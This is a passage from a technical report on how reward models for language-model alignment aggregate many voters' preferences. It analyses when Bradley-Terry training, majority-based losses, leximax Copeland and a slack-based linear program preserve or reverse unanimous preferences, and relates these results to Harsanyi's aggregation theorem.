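| $a'$ | (1.9, 1) | 1.475 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 1.250 | −1.0 | 0.51 |
| $b'$ | (0.9, 1) | 1.225 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| $c'$ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.025 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three voters score $c'$ higher than $c$, but the fitted reward scores it lower. Pairwise majority consistency fails too, because a linear reward could have produced the majority's ranking, $a, a', b, b', c', c$, and the fitted reward does not.

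An error of 0.04 on a training pair of nearly identical responses can become a large error on text that nobody has judged. A linear reward ranks two responses by the direction of the difference between their embeddings, and the gap in reward grows in proportion to the length of that difference. The embeddings of $c'$ and $c$ differ by $(-0.1, 0.05)$. If two responses to a new prompt differ by $(-2, 1)$, which is the same direction at twenty times the length, all three voters again prefer the first response, the majority voters by 0.5 and the minority voter by 2. The fitted reward scores the second higher by about 0.76.

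These constructions need enough candidates. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that when three candidates do not lie on one line, a linear reward in the plane can give them any rewards, up to an additive constant. If every voter has compared every pair and the Bradley-Terry loss has a finite minimum, the fit is then the same as if each candidate's score were chosen freely, and Pareto optimality holds. With a fourth candidate, Pareto optimality can fail. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives the corresponding condition for embeddings of $n$ numbers. A linear reward can produce every ranking if there are at most $n+1$ candidates and their embeddings are in general position (roughly, with no accidental alignments).

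An embedding has only thousands of entries, and preference datasets for language models usually contain far more candidates than that. The training data for InstructGPT's reward model, for example, included more than 130,000.

### Evidence from trained reward models

The examples so far keep the embedding fixed and assume that training reaches the exact minimum. Neither is true of most reward models in use. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) studies how the distance between two responses' embeddings affects training when the whole network changes.

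They start from the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, which determines how far one comparison moves the parameters in a training step. For the final layer, which converts an embedding $h$ into a reward, the size of the gradient is exactly

$$\underbrace{\big(1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big)}_{\text{prediction error}} \times \underbrace{\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert}_{\text{distance}},$$

where $w$ marks the preferred response and $l$ the other one. For the rest of the network, the same product, times a constant, is an upper bound if the embeddings change smoothly enough with the parameters. A pair of similar responses therefore produces a small update even when the model ranks it wrongly.

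The measurements agree with the formula. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs by prediction error, the gradients within each group still grew with distance. They also found that the reasoning category of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, had the smallest distances and gradients of any category. One reasoning pair consists of a correct program and a nearly identical one with a logical error. In a typical safety pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so the two texts have little in common.

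Xie and colleagues then divided each comparison's weight in the loss by its distance relative to a running average. They trained two small language models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons each. For all four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose by 3 to 8 percentage points on the reasoning category and by 1 to 2 points on average. Most of the gain came from pairs that lie close together. Accuracy fell slightly in some other categories. The largest drop was about 2 points on ordinary chat, for Llama trained on one of the datasets.

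The same correction would fix the two-prompt example. Prompt 2's difference vector has length 0.14, so dividing by length gives its comparison seven times the weight of prompt 1's. A factor of 3.3 is enough to restore the right order.

These experiments support one part of the budget account, that long comparisons dominate training in real networks as well as in the linear model. They do not measure violations of Pareto optimality, because Xie and colleagues scored their models against one preferred response per pair, which does not show whether people were unanimous. And although training corrects an error slowly when the gradient is small, a model trained for long enough might still correct it.

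### Whether richer models help

Hollender and Kraiczy tested two classes of reward functions that are more flexible than linear ones, while keeping the voters linear. They found that neither class restores the guarantee.

Their first theorem is that, for any fixed degree $k$, there is a dataset on which the polynomial of degree at most $k$ with the lowest loss violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The loss must be strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero, as the Bradley-Terry loss is. Three voters and embeddings of two numbers are enough. Two of the voters care only about the first number, $x$, and the third cares only about the second, $y$.

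The dataset has $k(k+1)+2$ candidates, and the voters agree about only one pair. Hollender and Kraiczy place both candidates of this pair at the origin and calculate the rewards that would minimise the loss if every other candidate had a free score. They then position the other candidates so that the function $-x-y$ gives exactly these rewards. In the linear case, with $k = 1$, the two other candidates are at about $(1.52, -2.04)$ and $(1.88, -2.75)$. From the origin to the first and then to the second, $x$ rises and $y$ falls by more than $x$ rises, so $-x-y$ rises along with $x$ and ranks these candidates as the two-voter majority does.

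For higher degrees, the candidates' positions must also rule out every other polynomial of degree $k$. Hollender and Kraiczy place $k+1$ candidates on each of $k$ parallel lines. If a second polynomial gave every candidate the same reward as $-x-y$, the difference between the two would be zero at all these points. A polynomial of degree $k$ that is zero at $k+1$ points of a line is zero on the whole line, so the difference would be a constant times a product of $k$ factors, one per line. It must also be zero at the origin, which lies on none of the lines, so the constant is zero and the two polynomials are the same.

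The last step moves one candidate of the agreed pair a tiny distance up and to the right of the other. All three voters now prefer the moved candidate because its $x$ and $y$ are both larger. The best polynomial is still close to $-x-y$, so it gives that candidate the lower reward.

The second theorem concerns small ReLU neural networks with one hidden layer of width $k$. Such a network adds up $k$ terms, each of which is zero on one side of a line and changes at a constant rate on the other, so its graph is a surface made of flat pieces joined along at most $k$ folds. Hollender and Kraiczy show that for every width of at least 2, there is a finite limit on the size of the parameters such that the best network within that limit violates Pareto optimality on some dataset.

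This proof also begins by placing the agreed pair at one point, and it works by leaving the network no spare folds:

- The target is a network with $k$ parallel folds and a different slope on each of $k$ strips. It gives every candidate its optimal free score.
- Each strip contains so many candidates that any competing network has at least three of them, not all on one line, on a single flat piece. Three such points determine the slope of the piece, so the competitor must have the same $k$ slopes.
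- For almost every choice of slopes, a network of width $k$ can only achieve this with parallel folds. Producing the slopes takes nearly all of its folds, and the rewards it has to match prevent it from bending near the agreed pair.

Every optimal network therefore has the same slope around that pair, and this slope runs against every voter's preference. As before, moving the two candidates slightly apart then produces the violation. The construction needs 27 candidates for a network of width 2 and 1,683 for width 10.

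Both theorems fix the size of the model first and then construct a dataset on which the model fails. An earlier version of the work, which Hollender and Kraiczy presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, summarized the polynomial result with the statement that added expressivity "does not resolve the issue". That is correct if the aim is a guarantee for every dataset.

A more flexible reward function can help preserve unanimous preferences within a given dataset. A polynomial of high enough degree can assign any rewards to a finite set of distinct candidates, so fitting it is equivalent to scoring each candidate independently. If the loss has a finite minimum and every voter has compared every pair, the fit then preserves every unanimous preference in the data. Large reward models may be closer to this situation than to the one in the theorems, since those that Xie and colleagues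 trained had two or three billion parameters for 80,000 comparisons. Such a fit still doesn't guarantee that the model will respect unanimous preferences about new responses.

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that their negative results extend to deeper networks on top of a fixed embedding and to fixed-architecture transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

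All of these results prove that reversals can happen without showing how often they do. The constructions are also unusual, because the voters agree about only one pair, and its two responses are nearly identical. When the voters are a few written principles, which agree more often than people do, the responses in an agreed pair could be as far apart as those in any other pair. On one real dataset, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* reports that a linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed about 2% of unanimous pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards keep every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, so the frequency of reversals depends heavily on which comparisons developers collect.

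## Repairs that cover only the candidates in the data

Loss-based training can reverse a unanimous preference because it adds up penalties, and those from many long comparisons can outweigh the penalty from one short one. Other ways of fitting a reward prevent these reversals. The two best-developed repairs guarantee axioms for the candidates in the data, but a new response gets its reward from the parameter vector alone, and the guarantees barely constrain which vector the fitting produces.

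### Counting majorities instead of votes

Ge and colleagues first tried changing what the loss counts. The usual loss adds a penalty for every voter whose preference the reward contradicts. Their majority-based loss adds one penalty for every pair on which the reward contradicts the majority:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{maj}}(\theta) = \sum_{(a,b)\,:\,\text{most voters prefer } a \text{ to } b} \ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big).$$

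A majority of 3 to 2 now counts as much as a unanimous 5 to 0. This is enough for pairwise majority consistency, provided that $\ell$ is nondecreasing and takes some value below $\ell(0)$. If a parameter vector produces the majority ranking, it orders every pair in the sum correctly, so scaling it up pushes every penalty towards its lowest possible value. A vector that produces any other ranking has at least one pair in the wrong order, and the penalty for that pair is at least $\ell(0)$, whatever the vector's length.

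Pareto optimality still fails, and choosing a different loss would not fix this. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only majority relations (which of two candidates more voters prefer, but not by how much) violates Pareto optimality on some profile. The problem is specific to linear rewards, since in ordinary voting the Copeland rule uses only majority relations and satisfies the axiom.

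The proof uses five voters and nine candidates with four-dimensional embeddings. Eight candidates lie on the axes at distance 1 from the origin, such as $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(-1,0,0,0)$. The ninth, $c^*$, is at $(0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$ and beats each of the others by majority. But no linear reward can rank $c^*$ first. Its reward is 0.2 times the sum of the four parameters, which is at most 0.8 times the largest absolute value among them. One of the axis candidates has a reward equal to that largest absolute value.

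The rule must therefore rank some other candidate above $c^*$. For each candidate this could be, Ge and colleagues construct a profile of five rankings in which every voter prefers $c^*$ to that candidate. These profiles all have the same majority relations, so the rule gives the same output on each of them, including the one where all five voters prefer $c^*$ to the candidate ranked above it.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects reduce each pair's labels to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. This discards the difference between a 5 to 0 vote and a 3 to 2 vote, which a linear rule needs to protect unanimous preferences.

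### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

The rule that Ge and colleagues settled on reads unanimous preferences as well as majority relations. They call it leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and it fills a ranking from the top down:

1. List every pair on which all voters agree. The final ranking has to respect the whole list.
2. Give each candidate its Copeland score, the number of rivals it beats by majority.
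3. Going down from the highest score, test whether some parameter vector can rank the candidate first while respecting the list. The first candidate to pass the test takes first place.
4. Keep that place fixed and fill the second place in the same way, then the third, and so on.

Each test is a linear program, and the number of tests grows at most with the square of the number of candidates.

In the nine-candidate example, $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$ have the highest Copeland scores after $c^*$, each beating six rivals. In one of the proof's profiles, every voter prefers $c^*$ to $(1,0,0,0)$. Without the list, the rule might still put $(1,0,0,0)$ first, depending on how it breaks the tie. With the list, it must put $(0,1,0,0)$, one voter's top choice, first, and $c^*$ comes second.

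Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a candidate first if most voters do, and keeps the winner in first place if a voter moves it up in their ranking.

The Kemeny rule, a more familiar voting rule, does worse. It picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, and its linear version picks only from rankings that a linear reward can produce. In the counterexample of Ge and colleagues, six voters' preferences reduce to seven conditions on the parameters: $\theta_1 > \theta_2$, $\theta_2 > \theta_3$ and so on up to $\theta_7 > \theta_1$. These form a cycle, so every parameter vector violates at least one. All six voters support the first condition, but it affects only one pair of candidates. Five of the six support each of the other conditions, which affect three pairs each. Violating the first condition adds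 6 contradicted votes, while violating any other adds a net 12, so the rule violates the one that all six voters support.

Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality relies on the linear model's assumption that each voter has a parameter vector that produces their complete ranking. Any voter's vector then respects every unanimous preference, so the tests in step 3 can't all fail. Soumya Nasipuri, Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Sanjukta Roy object in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that nobody can check this assumption without collecting complete rankings. If the assumption is false, there may be no vector that respects every unanimous preference, and then the rule can't fill even the first place.

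Ge and colleagues concede that complete rankings are unrealistic, but point out that the rule needs only the pairs on which voters are unanimous and the majority preference in each pair. Developers could estimate both from a sample. Alternatively, they could fit a parameter vector to each voter's comparisons and use it to complete that voter's ranking.

### What a ranking leaves open

The output of the rule is a ranking of the candidates in the data. To score anything else, a developer needs a parameter vector, and Ge and colleagues give a linear program that finds one. It accepts any $\theta$ that satisfies

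$$\langle\theta, x_a\rangle \ge \langle\theta, x_b\rangle + 1$$

whenever $a$ comes immediately above $b$ in the ranking, where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the embeddings. The program has nothing to maximise or minimise, so every vector in this region is as good as any other. They all rank the training candidates identically, but they can disagree about new ones.

An example constructed for this report shows how badly such a repair can fail. Two voters have the parameter vectors $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and the data contain two candidates, $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$. Both voters prefer $(1,0)$, so the rule ranks it first. The reward model later has to compare $(0,1)$ with $(0,0)$, and both voters would prefer $(0,1)$.

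| Parameter vector | Margin of (1, 0) over (0, 0), in the data | Margin of (0, 1) over (0, 0), unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1: (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 2: (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Accepted: (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Accepted: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Accepted: (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

The vector $(1,-1)$ satisfies every axiom on the training candidates but reverses both voters' preference on the new pair. Half of the directions the data permit do the same. Choosing the shortest accepted vector, $(1,0)$, doesn't help much because it scores the new pair equally. Only about a fifth of the permitted directions, those between the two voters' own, would keep every preference the voters share.

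Hollender and Kraiczy observe that a linear voter who prefers two comparison directions also prefers any sum of positive multiples of them. The same arithmetic applies to the fitted vector, so a repair on the training data carries over to every new pair whose comparison direction is such a sum of directions from the training ranking. For any other new pair, the repair does not guarantee the order, because some vector respects the whole training ranking and still reverses the pair. This follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities.

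In the example, the only training direction is $(1,0)$, so the repair covers pairs such as $(5,2)$ and $(3,2)$, which differ only in the first number. If the training data also ranked $(0,1)$ above $(0,0)$, the repair would cover any pair in which one response is at least as high on both numbers and higher on one. It would still not cover the direction $(-1,3)$, which both voters prefer by margins of 1 and 5, because the vector $(5,1)$ ranks both training pairs correctly but gives this direction a margin of $-2$.

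More data therefore help, since each new comparison direction can shrink the region of accepted vectors. With enough directions, it may hardly matter which vector the program returns. But the sums cannot fill any part of the embedding space until the data contain at least as many independent directions as the embedding has entries, and a language model's embedding has thousands.

The ranking also does not determine the size of the reward gaps. Multiplying $\theta$ by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but it affects the language model trained on the rewards as much as dividing the penalty for moving away from the model's starting point by ten.

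### A correction for each candidate

Nasipuri and colleagues do without any assumption about the voters. They add a separate correction $\varepsilon_c$, called slack, to each candidate's linear reward:

$$r(c) = \langle\theta, x_c\rangle + \varepsilon_c.$$

A linear program then chooses $\theta$ and the slacks together, with as little slack as possible:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\varepsilon}\ \sum_c |\varepsilon_c| \quad\text{subject to}\quad r(a) - r(b) \ge \eta \ \text{ for every } (a,b)\in\mathcal{P}, \qquad -1 \le \theta_j \le 1.$$

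Here $\eta$ is a small required margin, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs that the reward has to rank correctly. If the majority preferences contain no cycle, $\mathcal{P}$ consists of all of them, including the unanimous ones. If they contain a cycle, the method has to drop some. It orders the candidates by how many rivals beat them, fewest first, and drops every majority preference that contradicts this order. It never drops a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, every rival that beats $a$ also beats $b$, and $a$ itself beats $b$, so $b$ has more losses and comes after $a$.

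The program has a solution for any data because, even with $\theta = 0$, the slacks alone can put $m$ candidates in any order, with a total penalty of at most $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$. Every candidate's score is then set freely by its slack, which gives no score to new responses. Nasipuri and colleagues acknowledge that only the linear part can score unseen responses, so only $\theta$ is fit for deployment.

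The linear part can rank candidates badly even when the full reward ranks them perfectly. In one of their examples, a single voter ranks four candidates in the order $c_3, c_2, c_4, c_1$, and the one-dimensional embeddings of $c_1$ to $c_4$ are $-3$, $-2$, $-1$ and $60$. With $\eta = 1$, the program returns $\theta \approx -0.016$. The reward with the slacks ranks all six pairs correctly, but the linear part alone reverses four of them. Any positive $\theta$ would reverse only two.

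Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second term to the objective, weighted by a parameter $\lambda$. This term penalizes the linear part for every pair in $\mathcal{P}$ that it fails to separate by $\eta$. At $\lambda = 30$, the program returns a positive $\theta$ in the example and reverses only two pairs, while the total slack rises from 3.03 to 4.95.

This improves the linear part but can't restore its guarantee. The set $\mathcal{P}$ depends only on majority relations, because the program treats unanimous pairs the same as pairs decided by 3 to 2. The impossibility theorem of Ge and colleagues therefore applies to $\theta$. On some profiles, the deployed reward must reverse a unanimous preference among the training candidates, even if every voter is linear and leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality would have respected that preference.

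The guarantee does hold for $\theta$ alone when no slack is necessary, and Nasipuri and colleagues work out when that is. They call a profile linearly realisable if some parameter vector ranks every pair in $\mathcal{P}$ correctly. A profile is not linearly realisable exactly when some combination of the preferred comparison directions, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero, adds up to zero. For example, suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ have the embeddings 0, 1 and 2, and voters prefer $b$ to both of the others. The comparison directions, $1-0 = 1$ and $1-2 = -1$, add up to zero, so no $\theta$ can give both a positive margin.

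A profile may not be realisable even when every voter is linear. Ge and colleagues give an example with three linear voters and seven candidates in which no linear reward can produce the majority ranking. However, every profile is realisable when there are few enough candidates that a linear reward can rank them in any order.

Positive slack doesn't prove that a profile is unrealisable, because the required margin $\eta$ may be too large. A realisable profile has zero slack only if some vector within the bounds gives every pair a margin of at least $\eta$.

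### The deliberation experiment

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on data that Google DeepMind collected for the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on a question. Each trial used 500 randomly chosen questions, which gave 2,000 candidates, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. The linear part of the slack method reversed 1.39% of the pairs in $\mathcal{P}$, compared with 17.51% for a linear Bradley-Terry reward. Among unanimous pairs, the rates were 0.44% and 2.24%.

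These are error rates on the training data. Nasipuri and colleagues count reversals among the pairs in $\mathcal{P}$, which also define the program's constraints, and they describe no held-out set. Leaving out the slacks makes the test stricter, but it still uses the training statements. The results show that the method finds a vector that fits the comparisons it was given, but not that this vector would rank new statements better than the Bradley-Terry vector would.

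The distinction matters here because the model has many parameters relative to the data. Each question's four statements give three independent comparison directions, so if the embeddings have no accidental alignments, a vector of 768 numbers can reproduce any rankings, even random ones, on 256 of the 500 questions. A proper test on new questions would be easy to run, since every trial leaves 2,210 questions unused.

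Nasipuri and colleagues also repeated the experiment with shortened embeddings:

| Numbers in the embedding | All pairs reversed: slack method | All pairs reversed: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed: slack method | Unanimous pairs reversed: Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 200 | 22.12% | 24.40% | 8.44% | 6.70% |
| 250 | 20.60% | 23.91% | 8.04% | 6.29% |
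| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

The advantage over all pairs is about 2 points with embeddings of 150 numbers and 16 points with embeddings of 768. Longer embeddings may carry more information about what people like, or they may just let the program memorise more of the rankings. We can't tell which from error rates on training pairs. Lengthening the embedding is also not a complete remedy, because Dong and colleagues prove that a richer embedding loses less information but can expose more comparisons that no single score can rank consistently.

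On unanimous pairs, Bradley-Terry training did better than the slack method at every length except the full 768, likely because it counts each vote. All five votes on a unanimous pair pull the parameters in one direction, whereas a pair decided by 3 to 2 has three votes pulling one way and two the other. The slack method treats both kinds of pair alike, so when it can't satisfy every pair, it gives no priority to unanimous ones.

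The Bradley-Terry baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. Nasipuri and colleagues stopped its optimiser after at most 100 iterations and kept every parameter between −1 and 1. The slack method has the same bounds, but they hardly restrict it because it requires margins of only 0.00001. The Bradley-Terry loss favours much wider margins on pairs where voters agree, so limiting the parameters can by itself cause reversals, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's one-voter example.

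## Stating axioms over every possible comparison

An axiom can protect preferences about new responses only if its definition covers those responses. Dai and Fleisig proposed such definitions in 2024. Hollender and Kraiczy have since proposed another and proved that loss-based training satisfies it when the data are ideal. Both papers assume linear voters, meaning that voter $i$ prefers $a$ to $b$ when $\langle v_i, a-b\rangle$ is positive. Here $v_i$ is the voter's parameter vector, and $a$ and $b$ stand for the candidates' embeddings.

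### Dai and Fleisig's three axioms

Dai and Fleisig's definitions apply to scores, and they cover every prompt-response pair and a whole population of voters, many of whom never label anything. The definitions also include a margin $\varepsilon$, because very small differences in reward may not matter. For a reward model $f$ and any two candidates $a$ and $b$, they come to this:

| Axiom | If | Then |
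|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | every voter's reward for $a$ exceeds their reward for $b$ by more than $\varepsilon$ | $f(a) - f(b) > \varepsilon$ |
| Condorcet consistency | the voters' average reward for $a$ exceeds their average reward for $b$ by more than $\varepsilon$ | $f(a) - f(b) > \varepsilon$ |
| Consistency | for every sufficiently large group of voters, the model fitted to that group scores $a$ above $b$ by more than $\varepsilon$ | the model fitted to all voters does so too |

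They leave out axioms that only make sense for a single winner, such as the rule that a candidate whom most voters rank first must win.

Unanimity becomes easier to satisfy when it is extended from the annotators to the population. If the annotators belong to the population, they share any preference that the whole population shares, so a reward model that matches the annotators' shared preferences on every possible pair also matches the population's. However, the axiom applies to fewer pairs as the population grows, and to none if every preference has at least one opponent in the population.

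In voting theory, Condorcet consistency concerns majorities. Dai and Fleisig define it with an average that they mean to capture majority preference, but a candidate can have majority support and still lose on average. If three voters' margins for $a$ over $b$ are 1, 1 and −5, two of the three prefer $a$, but the average margin is −1, so the definition requires the reward model to score $b$ higher. This makes the axiom utilitarian, since it ranks candidates by total welfare. For a linear reward and $\varepsilon = 0$, only positive multiples of the average of the voters' vectors satisfy it, unless that average is zero.

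Ordinary comparisons do not contain enough information to satisfy this axiom reliably. If the third voter's margin were −1 instead of −5, all three voters would still choose the same responses, but the average margin would be positive and the axiom would require the opposite order. Annotators who answer somewhat at random, as in the Bradley-Terry model, reveal something about how strong their preferences are, because they contradict strong preferences less often. Halpern and colleagues point out that pooled answers still do not identify the average. Margins of 1, 1 and −2.5 make people choose $a$ 51.3% of the time, and so does a margin of about 0.05 for everyone. The first population's average is about −0.17 and the second's is positive, so the axiom requires opposite rankings for the same data.

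Consistency has a different problem, which is that every reward model satisfies it when it is read literally. The phrase "every sufficiently large group" includes the whole population, so the condition already contains the conclusion. The classical version avoids this by splitting the voters into separate groups and requiring that a rule that ranks $a$ above $b$ for each group also does so for all of them together. Noothigattu and colleagues showed that Bradley-Terry training can violate a version of this for datasets. In their example, training on each of two datasets ranked $a$ above $c$, but training on the merged data did not.

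### The constant that training leaves open

All three definitions also compare answers to different prompts. Bradley-Terry training cannot determine these comparisons because its loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. For example, if every voter gives an excellent answer to one prompt a higher reward than a poor answer to another, adding a large enough constant to all of the model's rewards on the second prompt makes the model rank the poor answer higher without changing the loss. If the model can score each answer independently, more comparisons between answers to the same prompt would not help.

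A linear reward can have the same gap. Suppose the first number in an embedding describes only the prompt and the second describes the quality of the answer. Two answers to one prompt always have the same first number, so comparison directions in the data are vectors such as $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -3)$, and the first entry of the parameter vector never affects the loss. If every voter's parameter vector is $(0,1)$, they all prefer $(1,2)$ to $(0,1)$. The parameter vector $(-5,1)$ fits the data just as well but gives these two candidates rewards of −3 and 1, which reverses the voters' ranking.

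This gap does not affect the standard use of a reward model. A constant added to all of a prompt's rewards multiplies the probability of every response by the same factor, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes that factor. The gap would matter if a developer used the score as an absolute measure, for example to discard every response that scores below 3. For training a language model, the axioms only need to cover pairs of responses to the same prompt. Restricting them this way also avoids assuming that people can meaningfully compare an answer about tax law with a poem.

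### Pareto optimality over all comparison directions

Hollender and Kraiczy state Pareto optimality without mentioning candidates or prompts. A linear voter's preference depends only on the comparison direction, so they apply the axiom to every direction $x$ in the embedding space. A parameter vector $\theta$ is Pareto optimal if

$$\langle v_i, x\rangle > 0 \ \text{ for every voter } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \langle\theta, x\rangle > 0.$$

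This is fully a whole-function axiom, since it covers directions that never occur in the data. It does not depend on how strongly voters prefer one response to another. Doubling the length of a voter's vector doesn't change which responses the voter prefers, so it doesn't change what the axiom requires.

Farkas's lemma shows what the axiom requires of a linear reward. Suppose at least one direction $d$ has the support of every voter. Then $\theta$ is Pareto optimal exactly when

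$$\theta = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n \quad \text{with every } w_i \ge 0 \text{ and at least one } w_i > 0.$$

If $\theta$ has this form and every voter prefers $x$, then $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is positive because it is a sum of terms $w_i\langle v_i,x\rangle$, none of which is negative and at least one of which is positive. Conversely, suppose $\theta$ does not have this form. If $\theta$ is zero, it fails the axiom because it gives $d$ a margin of zero. Otherwise, by Farkas's lemma, there is a direction $x$ with $\langle v_i, x\rangle \ge 0$ for every voter but $\langle\theta,x\rangle < 0$. Some voters may be indifferent to $x$, so the axiom might not cover it. But adding a small enough positive multiple of $d$ to $x$ makes every voter's margin positive while keeping $\theta$'s margin negative, and the resulting direction violates the axiom. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs,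 and Preferences* (2021) uses the same argument for a related condition on how the utility of a merged group depends on the utilities of its two parts.

The axiom requires nothing if no direction has everyone's support, as when two voters have exactly opposite vectors. This is unlikely when the voters are a few written principles. If none of their vectors is a weighted sum of the others, the equations $\langle v_i,x\rangle = 1$ have a solution $x$, which is a direction they all prefer.

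The characterisation explains the reversals in the earlier examples. In one, two voters with vectors $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ agreed on an unseen pair, but the accepted vector $(1,-1)$ reversed their preference. That vector is the first voter's minus the second's. In the six-candidate example adapted from Ge and colleagues, Bradley-Terry training returned about $(0.42, 0.09)$, which is 0.09 times the majority's vector $(0.25, 1)$ minus 0.40 times the minority voter's vector $(-1, 0)$. Because the minority voter has a negative weight, the model chooses between two responses that the majority's vector scores equally by preferring the one this voter likes less.

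### The connection to Harsanyi's theorem

Economists know a close relative of this result as Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, after John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are lists of probabilities for a fixed set of outcomes. People and society are both assumed to rank lotteries by expected utility. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state it in two parts:

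- If society is indifferent whenever every individual is, society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, and some weights may be negative.
- If society also weakly prefers one lottery to another whenever every individual does, there is such a sum in which no weight is negative.

The mathematics is nearly the same because expected utility is the inner product of a list of utilities and a list of probabilities. The utilities correspond to the parameter vector, and the difference between two lotteries corresponds to the comparison direction. The assumption that there is a direction everyone prefers also appears in this literature, where it is called "minimal agreement". According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, and later authors gave several correct proofs.

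*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of people's utilities when aligning a model. Neither result determines which weights to use. Copying one voter's vector and ignoring everyone else satisfies Pareto optimality, so the axiom allows a voter to be neglected, although it rules out working against one.

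For a linear reward and any $\varepsilon$ above zero, the margin in Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity also requires that some choice of weights add up to at least 1. With voters $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the reward vector $(0.5, 0.5)$ has weights of one sixth each and is Pareto optimal. But on a pair with comparison direction $(0.5, 0.5)$, both voters have a margin of 1.5 and the reward has a margin of 0.5, so it violates unanimity with $\varepsilon = 1$. Tripling the reward vector fixes this without changing any ranking. The condition therefore concerns the scale of the reward, and yes-or-no comparisons do not reveal the scale of the voters' own rewards.

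### How small an error breaks the axiom

When an embedding has more entries than there are voters, Pareto optimality over all directions is extremely strict. If the voters are three principles, the weighted sums of their vectors fill at most three dimensions of a space with thousands, and a fitted vector even slightly outside those dimensions violates the axiom for some direction. For example, suppose two voters have the vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and training returns $(1, 1, 0.28)$. Both voters prefer the direction $(1, 1, -10)$ by 1, but the fitted margin is $2 - 2.8 = -0.8$. Even if the third entry were only 0.001, the fitted vector would violate the axiom for the direction $(1, 1, -3000)$.

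These failures occur only when the voters' preferences are weak relative to how different the responses are. For directions of length 1, the vector $(1,1,0.28)$ agrees with both voters whenever both have margins above 0.14, because the error can lower the fitted margin by at most 0.28. The vector reverses about 1.2% of the directions that both voters prefer, if these are drawn uniformly at random. A version of the axiom that requires a margin and applies to directions of a fixed length would therefore tolerate small errors. Neither paper states this exact version, but it combines Dai and Fleisig's margin with Hollender and Kraiczy's directions.

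### A positive theorem for uniform data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that loss-based training can satisfy the strict axiom if the comparisons are symmetric enough. In their idealised setting, the difference vectors cover the unit sphere uniformly, and every voter judges every comparison. The theorem covers any loss that is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and increasing at zero, including the Bradley-Terry loss. If at least two voters have different directions, the loss has a minimum, and every parameter vector that attains it is Pareto optimal over all directions.

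The proof uses the symmetry of the data, which are distributed the same way in every direction. One voter's loss therefore depends only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to that voter's vector. At a given length, a smaller angle means a lower loss, because $\theta$ ranks more of the voter's comparisons correctly.

Now suppose $\theta$ reverses a direction $x$, of length 1, that every voter prefers. Reflect $\theta$ in the plane perpendicular to $x$:

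$$\theta' = \theta - 2\langle\theta,x\rangle\,x.$$

The reflection has the same length as $\theta$. Its inner product with voter $i$'s vector is larger by $-2\langle\theta,x\rangle\langle v_i,x\rangle$, which is positive because $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is negative and $\langle v_i,x\rangle$ is positive. So $\theta'$ is closer in angle to every voter's vector and has a lower loss for every voter, which means $\theta$ was not the minimum. (The published proof uses a slightly more complicated vector for the same purpose.) Two cases remain. If $\theta$ is nonzero but gives $x$ a margin of zero, a direction very close to $x$ still has every voter's support and gets a negative margin. If $\theta$ is the zero vector, moving it slightly towards $x$ lowers the loss.

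For the Bradley-Terry loss, the same symmetry gives the answer explicitly. Let $q(x)$ be the share of voters who prefer direction $x$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\int x\,\sigma\big(\langle\theta,x\rangle\big)\,dx = \int x\,q(x)\,dx.$$

The left side points along $\theta$. The right side adds up the directions that each voter prefers, and for a single voter these average to a vector along $v_i$ whose length is the same for everyone. The fitted vector therefore points along the sum of the voters' vectors, each scaled to length 1, so every voter gets the same weight however strong their preferences are. If all the voters' vectors already had the same length, the fitted vector would also satisfy Dai and Fleisig's Condorcet consistency with $\varepsilon = 0$.

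### When comparisons differ in length

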